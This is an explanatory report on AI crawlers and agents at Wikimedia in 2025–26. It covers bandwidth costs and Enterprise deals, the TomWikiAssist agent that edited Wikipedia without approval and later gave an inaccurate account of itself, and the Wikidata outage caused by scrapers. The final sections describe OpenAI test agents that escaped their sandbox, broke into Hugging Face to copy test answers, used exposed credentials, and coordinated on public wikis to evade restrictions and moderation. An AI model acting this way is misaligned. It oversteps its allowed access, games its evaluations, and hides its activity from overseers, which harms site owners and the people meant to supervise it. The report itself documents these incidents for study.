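The Foundation does not appear to have published a newer figure for either bandwidth or its most resource-intensive requests. In October 2026 it was still citing the 50% rise in bandwidth it reported in 2025, as Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) shows. Its annual plan for 2026–27 refers to "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" but gives no number for them. In February 2026 Chris Petrillo, by then head of product at Wikimedia Enterprise, gave a talk at Stanford. The abstract, in Stanford HAI's *Wikipedia in the Age of AI and Bots* (2026), says that language models had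 led to more incidents, also without giving a number.

There are newer figures for page views, and they are less dramatic. Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion views by bots in 2025. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) puts the views by Wikipedia's audience at nearly 15 billion a month, or about 180 billion a year. Together these suggest that bots made up about a third of the total:

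88 ÷ (88 + 180) ≈ 33%

This is close to the 35% that the Foundation gave in April 2025. The calculation is rough because it combines two sources, and Pew collected its data shortly before the year ended. Page views also exclude media downloads and API requests, so server load could have grown substantially without changing this share.

In a comment below the article by Kolbe and colleagues, HaeB had noted that bots already made up about 27% of page views in December 2020, well before the AI boom, according to Wikimedia's public statistics. He called the rise to 35% an increase "for sure, but not exactly dramatic". He also objected that the Foundation had presented the bots' 65% share of expensive requests as alarming without giving an earlier figure for comparison. Even polite crawlers would account for a large share of these requests, because they crawl everything.

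That criticism of the percentage is fair, but it doesn't show that the burden stayed the same. If human and bot traffic both doubled, the bots' share would not change, but the servers would have to handle twice as much traffic. An aggressive crawler can also bring down a service in a morning while barely changing the year's page views.

The cost is even harder to judge. In a December 2025 Reuters story carried by LexisNexis, Jimmy Wales said crawlers had forced Wikimedia to get more servers and memory, which "costs us a disproportionate amount", but he gave no figure. When a reader of *The Signpost* then asked how much of the budget this was, HaeB replied that he had seen no attempt to calculate it, but guessed it was a very small percentage. Both could be right, because the cost could be out of proportion to what crawlers contribute and still be a small part of a large budget.

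### Asking AI companies to pay

On 10 November 2025 the Foundation publicly asked AI companies to credit Wikipedia and to get its content through Wikimedia Enterprise. eWeek's *Wikipedia Tells AI Firms to Stop Scraping and Pay* was blunter than the Foundation's own request. Wales welcomed the use of Wikipedia for AI training. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Newsday, that companies should "chip in" for their share of the costs.

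Enterprise sells faster and more convenient access to text that remains free. A customer can request the latest version of one article, download a whole language edition in a file that Enterprise updates every hour, or receive changes as they happen. The last option removes much of the reason to crawl, because a crawler has to revisit millions of pages to find out which have changed. Wales added that Enterprise can filter out recent vandalism.

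Kolbe and colleagues objected to a Reuters headline that called the agreements "licensing deals". The people who wrote the articles own the copyright, so the Foundation can't sell a licence. It also hasn't gone to court to make companies pay for training. In autumn 2026 Wikimedia submitted a brief in a case about ChatGPT. It accepted that training can be fair use, an American exception to copyright, but argued that a chatbot must follow the licence when it fetches a page to answer a question. Rijo (2026) reported in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that the judge had not yet accepted the brief. Even if the court agreed with Wikimedia, chatbots would have to credit Wikipedia but wouldn't have to pay it.

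On 15 January 2026, Wikipedia's 25th birthday, Wikimedia Enterprise announced five new partners: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. They joined Google, Ecosia, Nomic, Pleias, ProRata and Reef Media. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. Enterprise did not disclose what any partner pays.

A month earlier Wales had singled out OpenAI, telling an interviewer that donors were not giving money "to subsidize OpenAI costing us a ton of money". OpenAI's absence from the list is consistent with that complaint but doesn't prove it. A company can collect Wikipedia's text from the free dumps without putting much load on the servers, and Enterprise may have had customers it didn't announce. Because so many impostors used OpenAI's name, the public evidence did not show how much of the cost OpenAI was responsible for. Asked about legal action, Wales said he didn't know, but thought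 that shaming companies "chock full of engineers who love Wikipedia" would probably be quite powerful.

The writer Molly White argues for this kind of arrangement in *Wait, not like that*. Many people who publish under free licences regret it when a rich company uses their work, and want to tighten the licence or restrict access. White thinks both responses do more harm than good. A stricter licence may not stop AI companies, which already train on material with all rights reserved, and restricting access shuts out readers who can't pay or can't solve the puzzles meant to stop bots. If a child learns from ChatGPT that carbon dioxide traps heat, the editor who explained it on Wikipedia has still succeeded. White worries instead that AI companies will exhaust the projects they draw on. A paid route for heavy users addresses this by separating their traffic from everyone else's and making them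 fund the extra load.

Her warning about walls also applies to some of the Foundation's own measures. Its user agent rules unintentionally blocked app developers and a researcher who had no connection with AI companies.

Khattar and Kostakis, two researchers at Tallinn University of Technology, are more critical of the deals. In *Mining the commons* (2026), they accept that charging companies for heavy use can be fair, but they object to deals that a few large firms negotiate in private. They argue that volunteers supply the material and the reputation, the companies keep the profits, and the Foundation gradually comes to depend on customers who can threaten to leave. They compare this to enclosure, the fencing of common land for private gain. The Foundation had signed a deal with Google in 2022, and Enterprise says it reached agreements with several companies over the year before the January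 announcement, although Khattar and Kostakis say the Foundation began pursuing deals only after its public appeal of November 2025.

The comparison with enclosure doesn't fit the text very well, because anyone can still download the dumps and use them as they like, although paying customers get a better service. It fits the media files better, because the Foundation introduced a strict speed limit for them without offering a public bulk download.

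Dependence on a few companies is a more plausible worry for the future than it was when the first deals were made. Enterprise brought in 4% of the Foundation's revenue in the year to June 2025, so losing a customer would not have threatened Wikipedia. Khattar and Kostakis propose a levy on heavy commercial use, more money for smaller language editions, community oversight, and a cap on the share of the budget that any one company may provide. The Foundation could easily meet such a cap while Enterprise's share is 4%, but volunteers couldn't check that it had unless it published what each customer pays.

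## March 2026: an AI agent edits Wikipedia and is banned

The crawlers had used up the Foundation's bandwidth and staff time, but they did not change the articles. In early March 2026, volunteers on the English Wikipedia found that an AI agent was writing articles under the account name TomWikiAssist, and the burden of dealing with it fell on them. The agent's owner was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm called Covexent.

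### The edits and the block

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest report on the case, dates the account's first edits to the first week of March. The agent worked on articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created new articles on Constitutional AI, a way of training a model on written principles, and Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the distant future, among others.

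Volunteer patrollers review every new article. According to Barrientos's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*, an editor called SecretSpectre was the first to recognise the writing style as a language model's. Patrollers raised the matter with the account on 6 March. The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

The account soon replied that it was an AI agent. It used Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act without a person prompting each step. It also disclosed this on its user page, where it took responsibility for checking its own facts and sources.

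Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account indefinitely for running an unapproved bot. Jacobs had not asked the Bot Approvals Group for permission. Applicants must describe the bot's task, and volunteers then check whether the community wants it done. A guideline already prohibited using language models to write new articles from scratch, so Jacobs would have been asking to do something the community had ruled out.

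Less than a week later, Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page, where a blocked account can usually still post, what the agent had been for and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent answered at length and named its operator. After further questions from editors, it posted a complaint under the heading "Conduct concerns", accusing one of them of incivility and harassment. It also treated requests for the operator's identity as an attack on a private individual, although it had already named him. Because of the block, it couldn't take the complaint to the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked uninvolved editors to do so. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

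After it was blocked, TomWikiAssist published a blog post, *The Interrogation*, on 12 March 2026, in which it called the block "Fair" but objected to the questions that followed. Gizmodo reports that the agent also wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### How autonomous the agent was

According to the blog post, Jacobs set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and he didn't review its edits before they went live. In *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, Jacobs told 404 Media that he saw "a bunch of important stuff missing from wikipedia" and thought the agent could add it.

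The blog posts are weaker evidence of autonomy because Jacobs admitted he "might have suggested" writing them. It is unclear from his wording how much he suggested, and the agent may still have chosen the arguments and the tone. But going public may well have been his idea, so the posts can't show that the agent decided by itself to protest against its ban.

Other evidence suggests that a person was involved in running the account. Editors twice posted a string of text meant to halt agents that run on Claude. After it failed the second time, one editor found signs that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

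The posts are also an unreliable record of events. In one, the agent claimed to have been editing "for weeks" before anyone objected, which is hard to reconcile with a start in the first week of March. The Wikipedian points out that *The Interrogation* leaves out the conduct complaint. A language model can produce a fluent but inaccurate account of its own motives, and nobody outside could check this agent's account against its instructions.

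Some editors wondered whether the account was an agent or a person pretending to be one. Another replied that it made no difference to how they should proceed. That is right about the block, since administrators have sufficient grounds to block an account that presents itself as an unapproved bot.

TomWikiAssist's post also argues that Wikipedia's rules have no place for the agent, which is not quite a bot or a person. But the bot policy covers Jacobs, because it makes operators responsible for their automated accounts. Someone who starts a program and lets it publish unreviewed edits is plainly a bot operator, especially if the program chooses its own articles.

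### Jacobs's objection and the editors' reasons

Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". He objected to attempts to halt the agent and find out who ran it, and predicted that such encounters would become "the new normal". Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as saying he was surprised at how upset some people were, that they seemed "disoriented and terrified", and that he was trying to empathise. According to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, he thought the community was burying its head in the sand.

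He has a point about the harm. The Wikipedian, though unsympathetic to the agent, concluded that the agent caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. The agent maintained that its edits cited verifiable sources, and the published accounts don't identify a serious error in the edits.

The editors worried about what the next agent might do. Lebleu told Adair (2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*) that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a scale no human editor could match, even one using a language model. Unpaid volunteers have to check what an agent writes on Wikipedia. Requiring approval before a bot starts makes its operator do the work of explaining and testing it. Jacobs's method left the checking to patrollers, who had not agreed to it and did not at first know what was making the edits.

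This is a good reason for blocking even an agent whose articles are decent. It doesn't justify everything that happened on the talk page, and Jacobs could reasonably object to strangers trying to identify him. But the editors had an ordinary reason for their questions, since the policy requires a responsible operator and they didn't know who that was.

### The policy of 20 March

Two weeks after patrollers flagged the agent, the English Wikipedia adopted a broader rule on text from language models. Some reports conflate the two events. Barrientos, for instance, writes that editors banned the agent under the new rules, but Lebleu had blocked it before the rules existed.

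Before the case, an attempt to extend the guideline beyond new articles had failed, according to Quartz, and in mid-February editors had begun discussing how to protect the site against AI agents. Lebleu, who proposed the new rule with help from the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, said reports about language models were overwhelming editors. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), Lebleu describes "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry".

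The central sentence, which 404 Media quotes in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content". The stated reason is that such text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. These require a neutral point of view and reliable sources that readers can check, and they exclude original research. There are two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing. They have to review the suggestions before using them, and the model may not add content of its own.
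- Editors may use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English.

Information Age, citing 404 Media, gives the result as 40 to 2. An editor whose username is the number 15,224 spelled out in words later put it at 45 to 2. Either count means about 95% support, though from fewer than 50 people. One critic of the rule, veteran editor David Lovett, told Adair that it wasn't strict enough. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, Wiki Education discourages its programme participants from using even the two exceptions.

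The prohibition applies to generated text, whether a person or a program saves it. A person who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article breaks the new rule without running a bot. An unapproved agent breaks the bot policy even if it only repairs broken links and adds no generated prose. If it also writes articles, as TomWikiAssist did, it now breaks both rules. The copyediting exception doesn't apply because the agent has no human writing of its own to polish.

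Agents therefore still fall mainly under the older bot policy, though editors disagreed about how well it fits them. Some argued that the rule on "bot-like editing" already covered agents, whatever technology they used. Others replied that the rule is aimed at fast, high-volume editing, while an agent can edit at a person's pace. In The Wikipedian's view, TomWikiAssist did so, although the agent described its editing as "at scale". But the bot policy also covers fully automated editing at any speed, so a slow agent still needs approval. A slow agent is harder to notice, however, and a better definition of a bot wouldn't change that.

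The rule applies only to the English Wikipedia, and a Foundation spokesperson told Gizmodo that other language editions were still discussing AI. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) shows that the prohibition was still in force in October 2026.

### Proposals to label AI edits

In May, researchers at Clarkson University argued in *Labeling the Spectrum of AI Involvement* (Ahamed, Wang and Matthews, 2026) that a ban on generated text is impossible to enforce and that Wikipedia should instead encourage editors to disclose how they used AI. Wikipedia's software already tags edits, for example to mark changes made on a phone, but other editors can learn little from these tags about the use of AI.

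The proposal has six levels of AI involvement, based on how much of the final text came from a model and whether a person checked it. The lightest, "AI-Polish", covers corrections to grammar and style. "AI-Outline" means that a model supplied the structure and a person wrote the prose, "AI-Expanded" means that a model turned a person's notes into paragraphs, and "AI-Draft" means that a model wrote the first version. The heaviest level is for output that nobody reviewed. Ahamed and colleagues rejected a yes-or-no label because it would treat a grammar check the same as a complete draft.

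Editors would choose tags from a checklist when they save a change. The tags would appear in the article's history, and programs could read them through the API. A company that wanted to train only on human writing could use them to filter out the rest. The scheme is an academic proposal that Wikipedia has not adopted, and its designers accept that it would first have to go through the community's usual discussions.

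Its reception in *The Signpost* was mixed. Bayer (2026), in *Proposed tagging system for AI involvement*, noted that the paper's summary of the community's views seemed to predate the March policy, and that the paper relied on a 2020 source for the difficulty of detecting AI text. In the comments, the editor named after the number 15,224 pointed out that Wikipedia also forbids undisclosed paid promotion, though it can't completely stop that either. HaeB, who defended the decision to cover the paper, agreed that a rule can be useful even if it can't be perfectly enforced.

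The March policy creates a more practical difficulty for the scheme, because an English Wikipedia editor who chose "AI-Draft" for a passage in an article would now be reporting a violation. Ahamed and colleagues recognise that editors hide their tools to avoid blame for a machine's mistakes, and a ban gives editors another reason to do so. Tags could still work for copyediting and translation, which the policy allows, or on wikis with looser rules. They would do little about a hidden agent, because its operator could leave the boxes empty. Even an accurate tag describes only the text, and volunteers would still need to know who could stop the program that wrote it.

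### Why a known operator mattered

Lebleu said of TomWikiAssist, "We got pretty lucky with this one operating in the open". But the agent put the notice on its user page only after patrollers had caught it. From then on, it largely followed the existing rules. It made every edit under the same account name, so volunteers could find them all, and one block stopped the editing. Lebleu could ask questions on the talk page, and the answers led to a person.

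Wikipedia could block the agent without knowing who Jacobs was. The operator matters afterwards, because only the operator can switch the agent off, correct it or apply for approval. The agent's promise to take responsibility for its sources meant little unless a person was accountable for it.

Finding that person was awkward even in this case, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity and nobody had planned for an agent that published its owner's name without being asked. Editors also couldn't be sure the name was correct until Jacobs talked to journalists.

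On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was adding generated text to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which hide the origin of requests by routing them through other people's home connections. Administrators blocked it too, but they knew of no operator they could ask about its purpose or any other accounts. If whoever ran it had opened a new account, volunteers would have had to detect it again from its writing and behaviour.

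A block also has no effect outside the wiki. AI Weirdness describes an agent that submitted code to an open-source project that didn't accept AI contributions. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the project, blocked it, the agent published a blog post calling him a prejudiced gatekeeper. More angry posts followed. Shambaugh had no way to make the agent's operator turn it off, and six days passed before someone claiming to be the operator came forward and denied having ordered the attacks.

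Jacobs confirmed that TomWikiAssist was his. By contrast, when the Foundation linked unauthorised activity on its sites to OpenAI's agents that October, it could say only that it believed OpenAI was the operator (Holt, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, 2026).

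## May 2026: the Wikidata Query Service outage

Two months after volunteers blocked TomWikiAssist, automated traffic disrupted the Wikidata Query Service for nearly four days. The bot policy did not help this time, because it governs editing and the programs that overloaded the service were only querying it.

The outage lasted 94 hours and 40 minutes, from 15:10 UTC on Thursday 7 May to 13:50 UTC on Monday 11 May, according to Wikimedia's incident report, which is summarised in Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). At its peak, half of all outside requests timed out. Six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old. The outage was partial because it affected the service's servers in Virginia but not those in Texas.

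### Why a query can cost more than a page

People edit Wikidata in Wikibase, a version of MediaWiki adapted for data. The query service holds a separate copy of the facts in Blazegraph, a database built for searching. Blazegraph stores each fact as a statement with a subject, a property and a value, such as "France – capital – Paris". A query, written in a language called SPARQL, is a pattern of such statements with some parts left blank. The database has to find every combination of facts that fits the pattern.

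Caching helps much less with queries than with articles, because a query can combine facts in a way nobody has tried before. As a hypothetical example, if a caching server takes a millisecond to return a page and a query keeps a processor busy for 30 seconds, the query uses as much server time as 30,000 page views.

A query's length is a poor guide to how much work it creates for the server. Wikidata's *Report a technical problem/WDQS and Search*, a page where users describe faults, has an example from March 2026. A user's six-line query requested a list of people, what each person was part of, and the name of that larger group. Some of the people were not part of anything, which left the group unspecified, so the query matched everything in the database that had a name. This could put a heavy load on the server or crash the user's browser.

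In another case on the same page, a program asked for every class of object under "sculpture", and the reply broke off after more than 17 million characters. An engineer explained that the service reports success and starts sending results before it has found them all. If the server then runs out of time or memory, the user gets an incomplete answer with a success code.

### An unmaintained database

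Relying on Blazegraph was risky long before May. *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026) recounts that Amazon hired Blazegraph's developers soon after Wikidata committed to using it. The code remained free to use, but the people who understood it had gone to work on a proprietary product. Bluerasberry dates the last major update to 2015, while Wikidata's *New Database Backend for WDQS*, a staff proposal to replace Blazegraph, says that nobody has maintained it since 2018.

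Legoktm, who worked on MediaWiki at the Foundation at the time, wrote in the comments below Bluerasberry's article that Blazegraph was the third choice. The first was a system that staff would have built themselves. The second was a database called Titan, whose developers left for another company in roughly the week when the Foundation was settling on it. When Blazegraph's developers left too, the team kept using it because it had already started again twice. Legoktm wasn't sure that this was the wrong decision.

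Another commenter, Bawolff, thought the Foundation's mistake came afterwards, when it didn't take over Blazegraph. The project had essentially two developers, so Bawolff thought the Foundation could have hired a couple of people to continue it. A third commenter put the Foundation's net assets and endowment at $300 million or more, and thought this was enough to add capacity well before a crisis. The scrapers set off the outage, but the Foundation had relied for years on software it knew nobody was maintaining.

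Meanwhile Wikidata kept growing. About a third of its items described scholarly articles, and in January 2026 the Foundation finished moving these into a separate query database to reduce the load on the main one. Bluerasberry, who discloses being one of the developers of Scholia, a site that uses Wikidata to profile researchers, writes that Scholia's team found the separate database unusable. The article estimates that the split would delay a crash by two years. The staff proposal is less dramatic but also says that such measures only delayed the problem. It reports about one incident a week serious enough to affect the service's reliability targets.

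An overloaded server can also take a long time to recover. Zbyszko, an engineer on the service, described one of the most common faults as a "GC death spiral". GC stands for garbage collection, in which a program clears memory it no longer needs. A server short of memory can end up doing little else and stop answering queries. Restarting the server solves that problem, but it then needs time to catch up on the updates it missed.

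The service had also struggled in the weeks before the outage. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* (2026), staff reported that several clients had strained the service at the same time for five days from 2 April. The automatic defences didn't stop them, and engineers had to intervene manually. Users traced the start of the trouble to shortly after 15:00 UTC on 25 March, almost exactly when Wikimedia switched its main data centre from Texas to Virginia. One user asked whether the switch was the cause. A staff member asked around, but the discussion contains no answer. The question is still relevant to the May outage because Virginia was again the site that failed.

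### From overload to stale data

The engineers' account of the outage, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), describes two faults, the first of which set off the second. "Eqiad" is the engineers' name for the Virginia data centre.

On 7 May scrapers began sending large numbers of queries to the public query service. Blazegraph couldn't keep up, and queries timed out for many users. By 17:00 UTC, updates from Wikidata to every query server in Virginia were also delayed beyond the service's targets.

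The servers fell behind because of how they receive updates. When somebody edits Wikidata, a central process works out what has changed and sends out a stream of updates. On each server, a program called the streaming updater consumer writes them into a copy of Wikidata in the Blazegraph database. This program has to share Blazegraph with everyone running queries.

The query service also had its own throttle to stop any one client from using too much. The throttle is a token bucket, which gives each client an allowance that refills steadily. Requests use up the allowance, and a client with none left gets a 429 error. Nobody had exempted Wikimedia's own updater, so when the database became overloaded, the throttle started to reject its updates along with the scrapers' queries.

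A slow database could cause this if the allowance is measured in processing time. Suppose each client may use 60 seconds of processing time per minute and the updater normally needs 20. If the overload makes every update take four times as long, the updater needs 80 seconds and the throttle rejects a quarter of its work. The server then falls 15 minutes further behind every hour, even though the updater sends no more updates than usual.

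The throttle had also stopped an earlier version of the updater on one server on 8 August 2017, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, and that server then made no further updates. "Updates should definitely be excluded", one engineer wrote. The person who reported the fault thought it would be better to make the updater respond properly to throttling than to treat it as a special case. That was reasonable for a single failure on one server, but Wikimedia later replaced much of the updater, and nine years after the first fault the throttle could still block the new one.

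In the third step, the problem spread from the query service to Wikidata itself. Wikidata has a safeguard called maxlag, which delays bots when the servers fall behind. Each bot request includes a maximum lag, usually five seconds. If the lag exceeds that limit, the server refuses the request and the bot tries again later. Staff explained in April that they also start to slow bots down when the query service stays more than 10 minutes behind. People editing by hand take priority because the software's designers didn't want to waste editors' time by rejecting their edits.

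The Foundation had linked the two systems because very fast editing on Wikidata can overload the query service. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rate limiting of edits on WDQS* mentions two incidents in which this happened. Slowing the bots reduces the number of updates, which gives the service time to catch up. But lag also depends on outside queries, according to the original request for the link, also on Wikimedia Phabricator, and in May those queries were the problem. Making bots wait may have kept the backlog from growing faster, but it did nothing about the scrapers and stopped useful work on Wikidata.

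Bot owners quickly noticed the problem. One user saw the lag drop from 51 minutes to about five seconds at 10:00 UTC, start growing again shortly after 11:00 and pass eight minutes by 17:30. These times match the engineers' log for Friday 8 May, when they took the main query servers in Virginia out of service at 9:44 and put them back at 10:51. The lag probably dropped because the slow servers had been removed, and it grew again after they returned.

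The safeguard caused the most trouble for the bots that obeyed it. One owner wrote that his bots kept crashing and that people told him to fix them, even though the bots were only following the rules. Some users blamed QuickStatements 3.0, a tool for making long lists of edits to Wikidata, because an editor had just used it to start a large import. Its developer said that it used a different API and didn't handle maxlag directly. Since January it had also ignored the waiting times that the server suggested, some as long as six hours. The user who had watched the lag return pointed out that it was growing on a day with few QuickStatements edits, so the tool probably wasn't the cause. But its edits could continue while bots that respected maxlag had to stop.

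Stale data may have been a worse problem for users than errors, because a query that times out has obviously failed, while an answer from a server that is 20 hours behind looks normal. A query for a city's mayor could return someone who had left office the day before. A server that received no updates at all would have been 20 hours behind by late Friday morning and almost 95 hours behind by the end. If the worst lag was not much above 20 hours, the servers must have been receiving some updates or catching up at times.

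### Finding the scraper

On Friday the engineers took the Virginia servers out of service so that the waiting updates could go through. This worked briefly. When the lag started to grow again, they limited the clients sending the most aggressive queries and causing timeouts. They applied these limits worldwide, at the caching centres, so the requests would not reach the database.

The limits reduced the timeouts, but the lag kept rising. An engineer already had a simple change that would let the updater past the throttle, but didn't want to install it just before a weekend without thinking through the side effects. That caution makes sense because few people understand the database well. As a result, staff had to add limits and restart Blazegraph by hand where necessary over the weekend.

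The outage was still going on Saturday evening, when someone complained on Wikidata's problem page that it "shouldn't take 65 seconds to fetch a list of cats". They also sometimes got an error page instead of an answer.

The engineers had missed a scraper because they chose whom to limit using Turnilo, a tool that analyses a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects. Sampling is sensible at this scale. Wikimedia usually receives more than 130,000 requests a second, judging by the peak after Pope Leo's election, so the sample contains about 1,000 a second. A crawler that fetches a million pages will appear in it nearly 8,000 times.

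The method works less well for a client that makes a small number of very expensive requests. If each request has an independent 1 in 128 chance of entering the sample, the chance that none of a client's 100 queries appears is:

(127/128)^100 ≈ 0.46, or 46%

| Queries sent | Average number in the sample | Chance that none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 46% |
| 500 | 3.9 | 2% |
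| 1,000 | 7.8 | 0.04% |

Even a client that appears in the sample may go unnoticed. A client that sends 100 queries has only about an 18% chance of appearing at least twice, and a single line looks the same whether the request fetched a cached article or ran a query that occupied the database for a minute.

But bad luck is probably not the whole explanation. The engineers did not publish how many queries the scraper sent, but a client that kept a group of servers overloaded for days probably sent far more than 100. If it sent 10,000, about 78 would have appeared in the sample. Those could still be hard to spot among millions of other requests, especially if they came from many addresses. The engineers may also have looked at a short period that contained only a few of them.

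On Monday 11 May staff examined the query service's complete logs, both stored and live, and found a scraper that the sample hadn't revealed. They blocked requests with its characteristics, and the rate of timeouts returned to normal. Servers that were far behind stayed out of service until they had caught up. By late that afternoon fewer than 5% of queries were failing.

Staff had needed the same method six months earlier. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records that they found no obviously abusive traffic with their usual tools, so two of them searched the query logs, which contain the text of each query, the user agent string and the result. They blocked one client that had a generic name and seemed to send only malformed queries, but the overload had already ended, so they couldn't tell whether this helped. They planned to repair a dashboard that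 would make such searches easier. In May the engineers still began with the sample, and four days passed before they found the remaining scraper.

The records from May attribute the outage to "aggressive" scrapers and do not name a company. Engineers can block a scraper by recognising a pattern in its requests, without knowing who runs it. The Foundation first said in October that traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to the outage, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026).

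### Repairs and a new database

The engineers planned to exempt the updater from the throttle as part of their current work. Scrapers could still make queries time out, but the throttle would no longer reject Wikimedia's updates. The updates could still be slow, because they would compete with queries for the same processors and memory. Staff also decided to add instructions to their emergency procedures for reading the logs in real time, and began looking for better ways to analyse the service's traffic.

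They also wanted to throttle requests before they reached the query service. A limit inside the service takes effect only after a request arrives, so the service still has to do some work to refuse it. In 2025, a participant in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Find a solution for SPARQL federation* had asked whether Wikimedia could apply the limits at the caching centres instead. During the outage, an engineer wrote that the right place was the REST Gateway, a shared entry point that handles API requests before passing them to the service behind it.

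According to Novaknown, the emergency limits also restricted legitimate users, and Wikimedia later lifted them. In January, a hasty block had similarly blocked a legitimate bot that made two requests an hour. Such mistakes are hard to avoid during an outage, because a researcher's script and a scraper may both send long, unusual queries, and the service stays down for everyone while engineers work out which is which.

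Replacing Blazegraph would be a more lasting repair. The Foundation decided to do this before the outage. It announced a schedule in September 2025, and by February 2026 it had narrowed the choice to two databases, Virtuoso and QLever. The staff proposal recommends QLever, from the University of Freiburg. In tests between October and March, QLever loaded all of Wikidata and met or exceeded every performance target. That could allow the Foundation to reunite the two halves of the data, although Bluerasberry suspects that staff are sceptical about including the citations at all.

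Bluerasberry writes that both candidates have 10 to 100 times Blazegraph's capacity. Bawolff wanted "allegedly" added to that sentence, because Blazegraph was also marketed as capable of more than Wikidata ever got from it. He noted that the published benchmarks didn't appear to test many people querying at once while editors kept changing the data. The service failed under those conditions in May. The Foundation's later tests replayed some real traffic, which partly addresses his concern, but the proposal itself describes them as limited.

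Bawolff also saw a risk that the service would again depend on an abandoned database. QLever is largely the work of one professor and a changing group of students. Bawolff counted about five reasonably active contributors, and he thinks the Foundation should pay people to work on it. The staff proposal would instead separate the database from the rest of the service, so that replacing it again would require fewer changes. Someone would still have to find and test the new database.

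Users may also have to rewrite many of their queries if the new service follows the SPARQL standard, because Wikidata's queries rely on a customised version. Scholia has already moved to a copy of Wikidata that runs on QLever, and its developers had to change about 400 queries.

A faster database would help with scrapers only up to a point. If each query takes a tenth of the computing work, a scraper has to send ten times as many to cause the same overload, which is easy for a program, so the new service will also need usage limits. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, staff planned to begin development in April 2026 and open an early version to selected users in July, with its public side behind the REST Gateway.

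The full migration is due by summer 2027, and Blazegraph has to keep running until then. On 15 July 2026, a user reported that lag was again stopping queries and bots. On 28 July, another user reported that the lag had been very high for the past 24 hours.

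## July to September 2026: OpenAI's agents are found on other sites

After the query service recovered in May, the Wikimedia Foundation's engineers blamed scrapers but named no company. Over the next four months, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers and written thousands of posts on other people's websites. Many of those sites were wikis, and the earliest posts date from 11 May, the day the outage ended. The shared date is not evidence of what caused the outage, but the Foundation had reason to search its own records because it runs hundreds of wikis that almost anyone can edit.

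### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. It did not know whose agents they were until OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

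OpenAI (2026) said it had been using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left off the safeguards that its public products have. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they broke out of the restricted environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke into the site to copy them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

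OpenAI had asked these models to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, so the breach is a poor guide to what an agent might do during ordinary research. But the same report contained an early sign of wider activity. OpenAI's models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and had used public websites to store text and take screenshots.

OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assess the models' behaviour. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and took no payment for this work, confirmed that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised "message board". It focused on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, so its investigation doesn't cover the weeks when agents were posting on wikis.

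### Thousands of posts on DseWiki

The breach prompted the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen to look for other agents on the open web. They published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on 4 September. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website a program with read-only access might still be able to change, and then used a script to explore each suggestion. One suggestion was UseModWiki, the software Wikipedia ran on in its first year.

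The search led to DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that has no connection with Wikimedia. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May and June 2026 it received about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and counted roughly 18,000 posts, including some on other sites such as Uncyclopedia, a parody of Wikipedia. Reuters gave a lower figure of more than 15,000 edits, according to tbreak.

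The agents were answering several rounds of timed questions by looking things up on the web. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* notes that the task did not tell them to work together. They still posted answers and links to sources for other agents. Some tried to predict the next questions, and others kept pages that helped them estimate when their sessions would end. They also exchanged advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions and the wiki's moderation.

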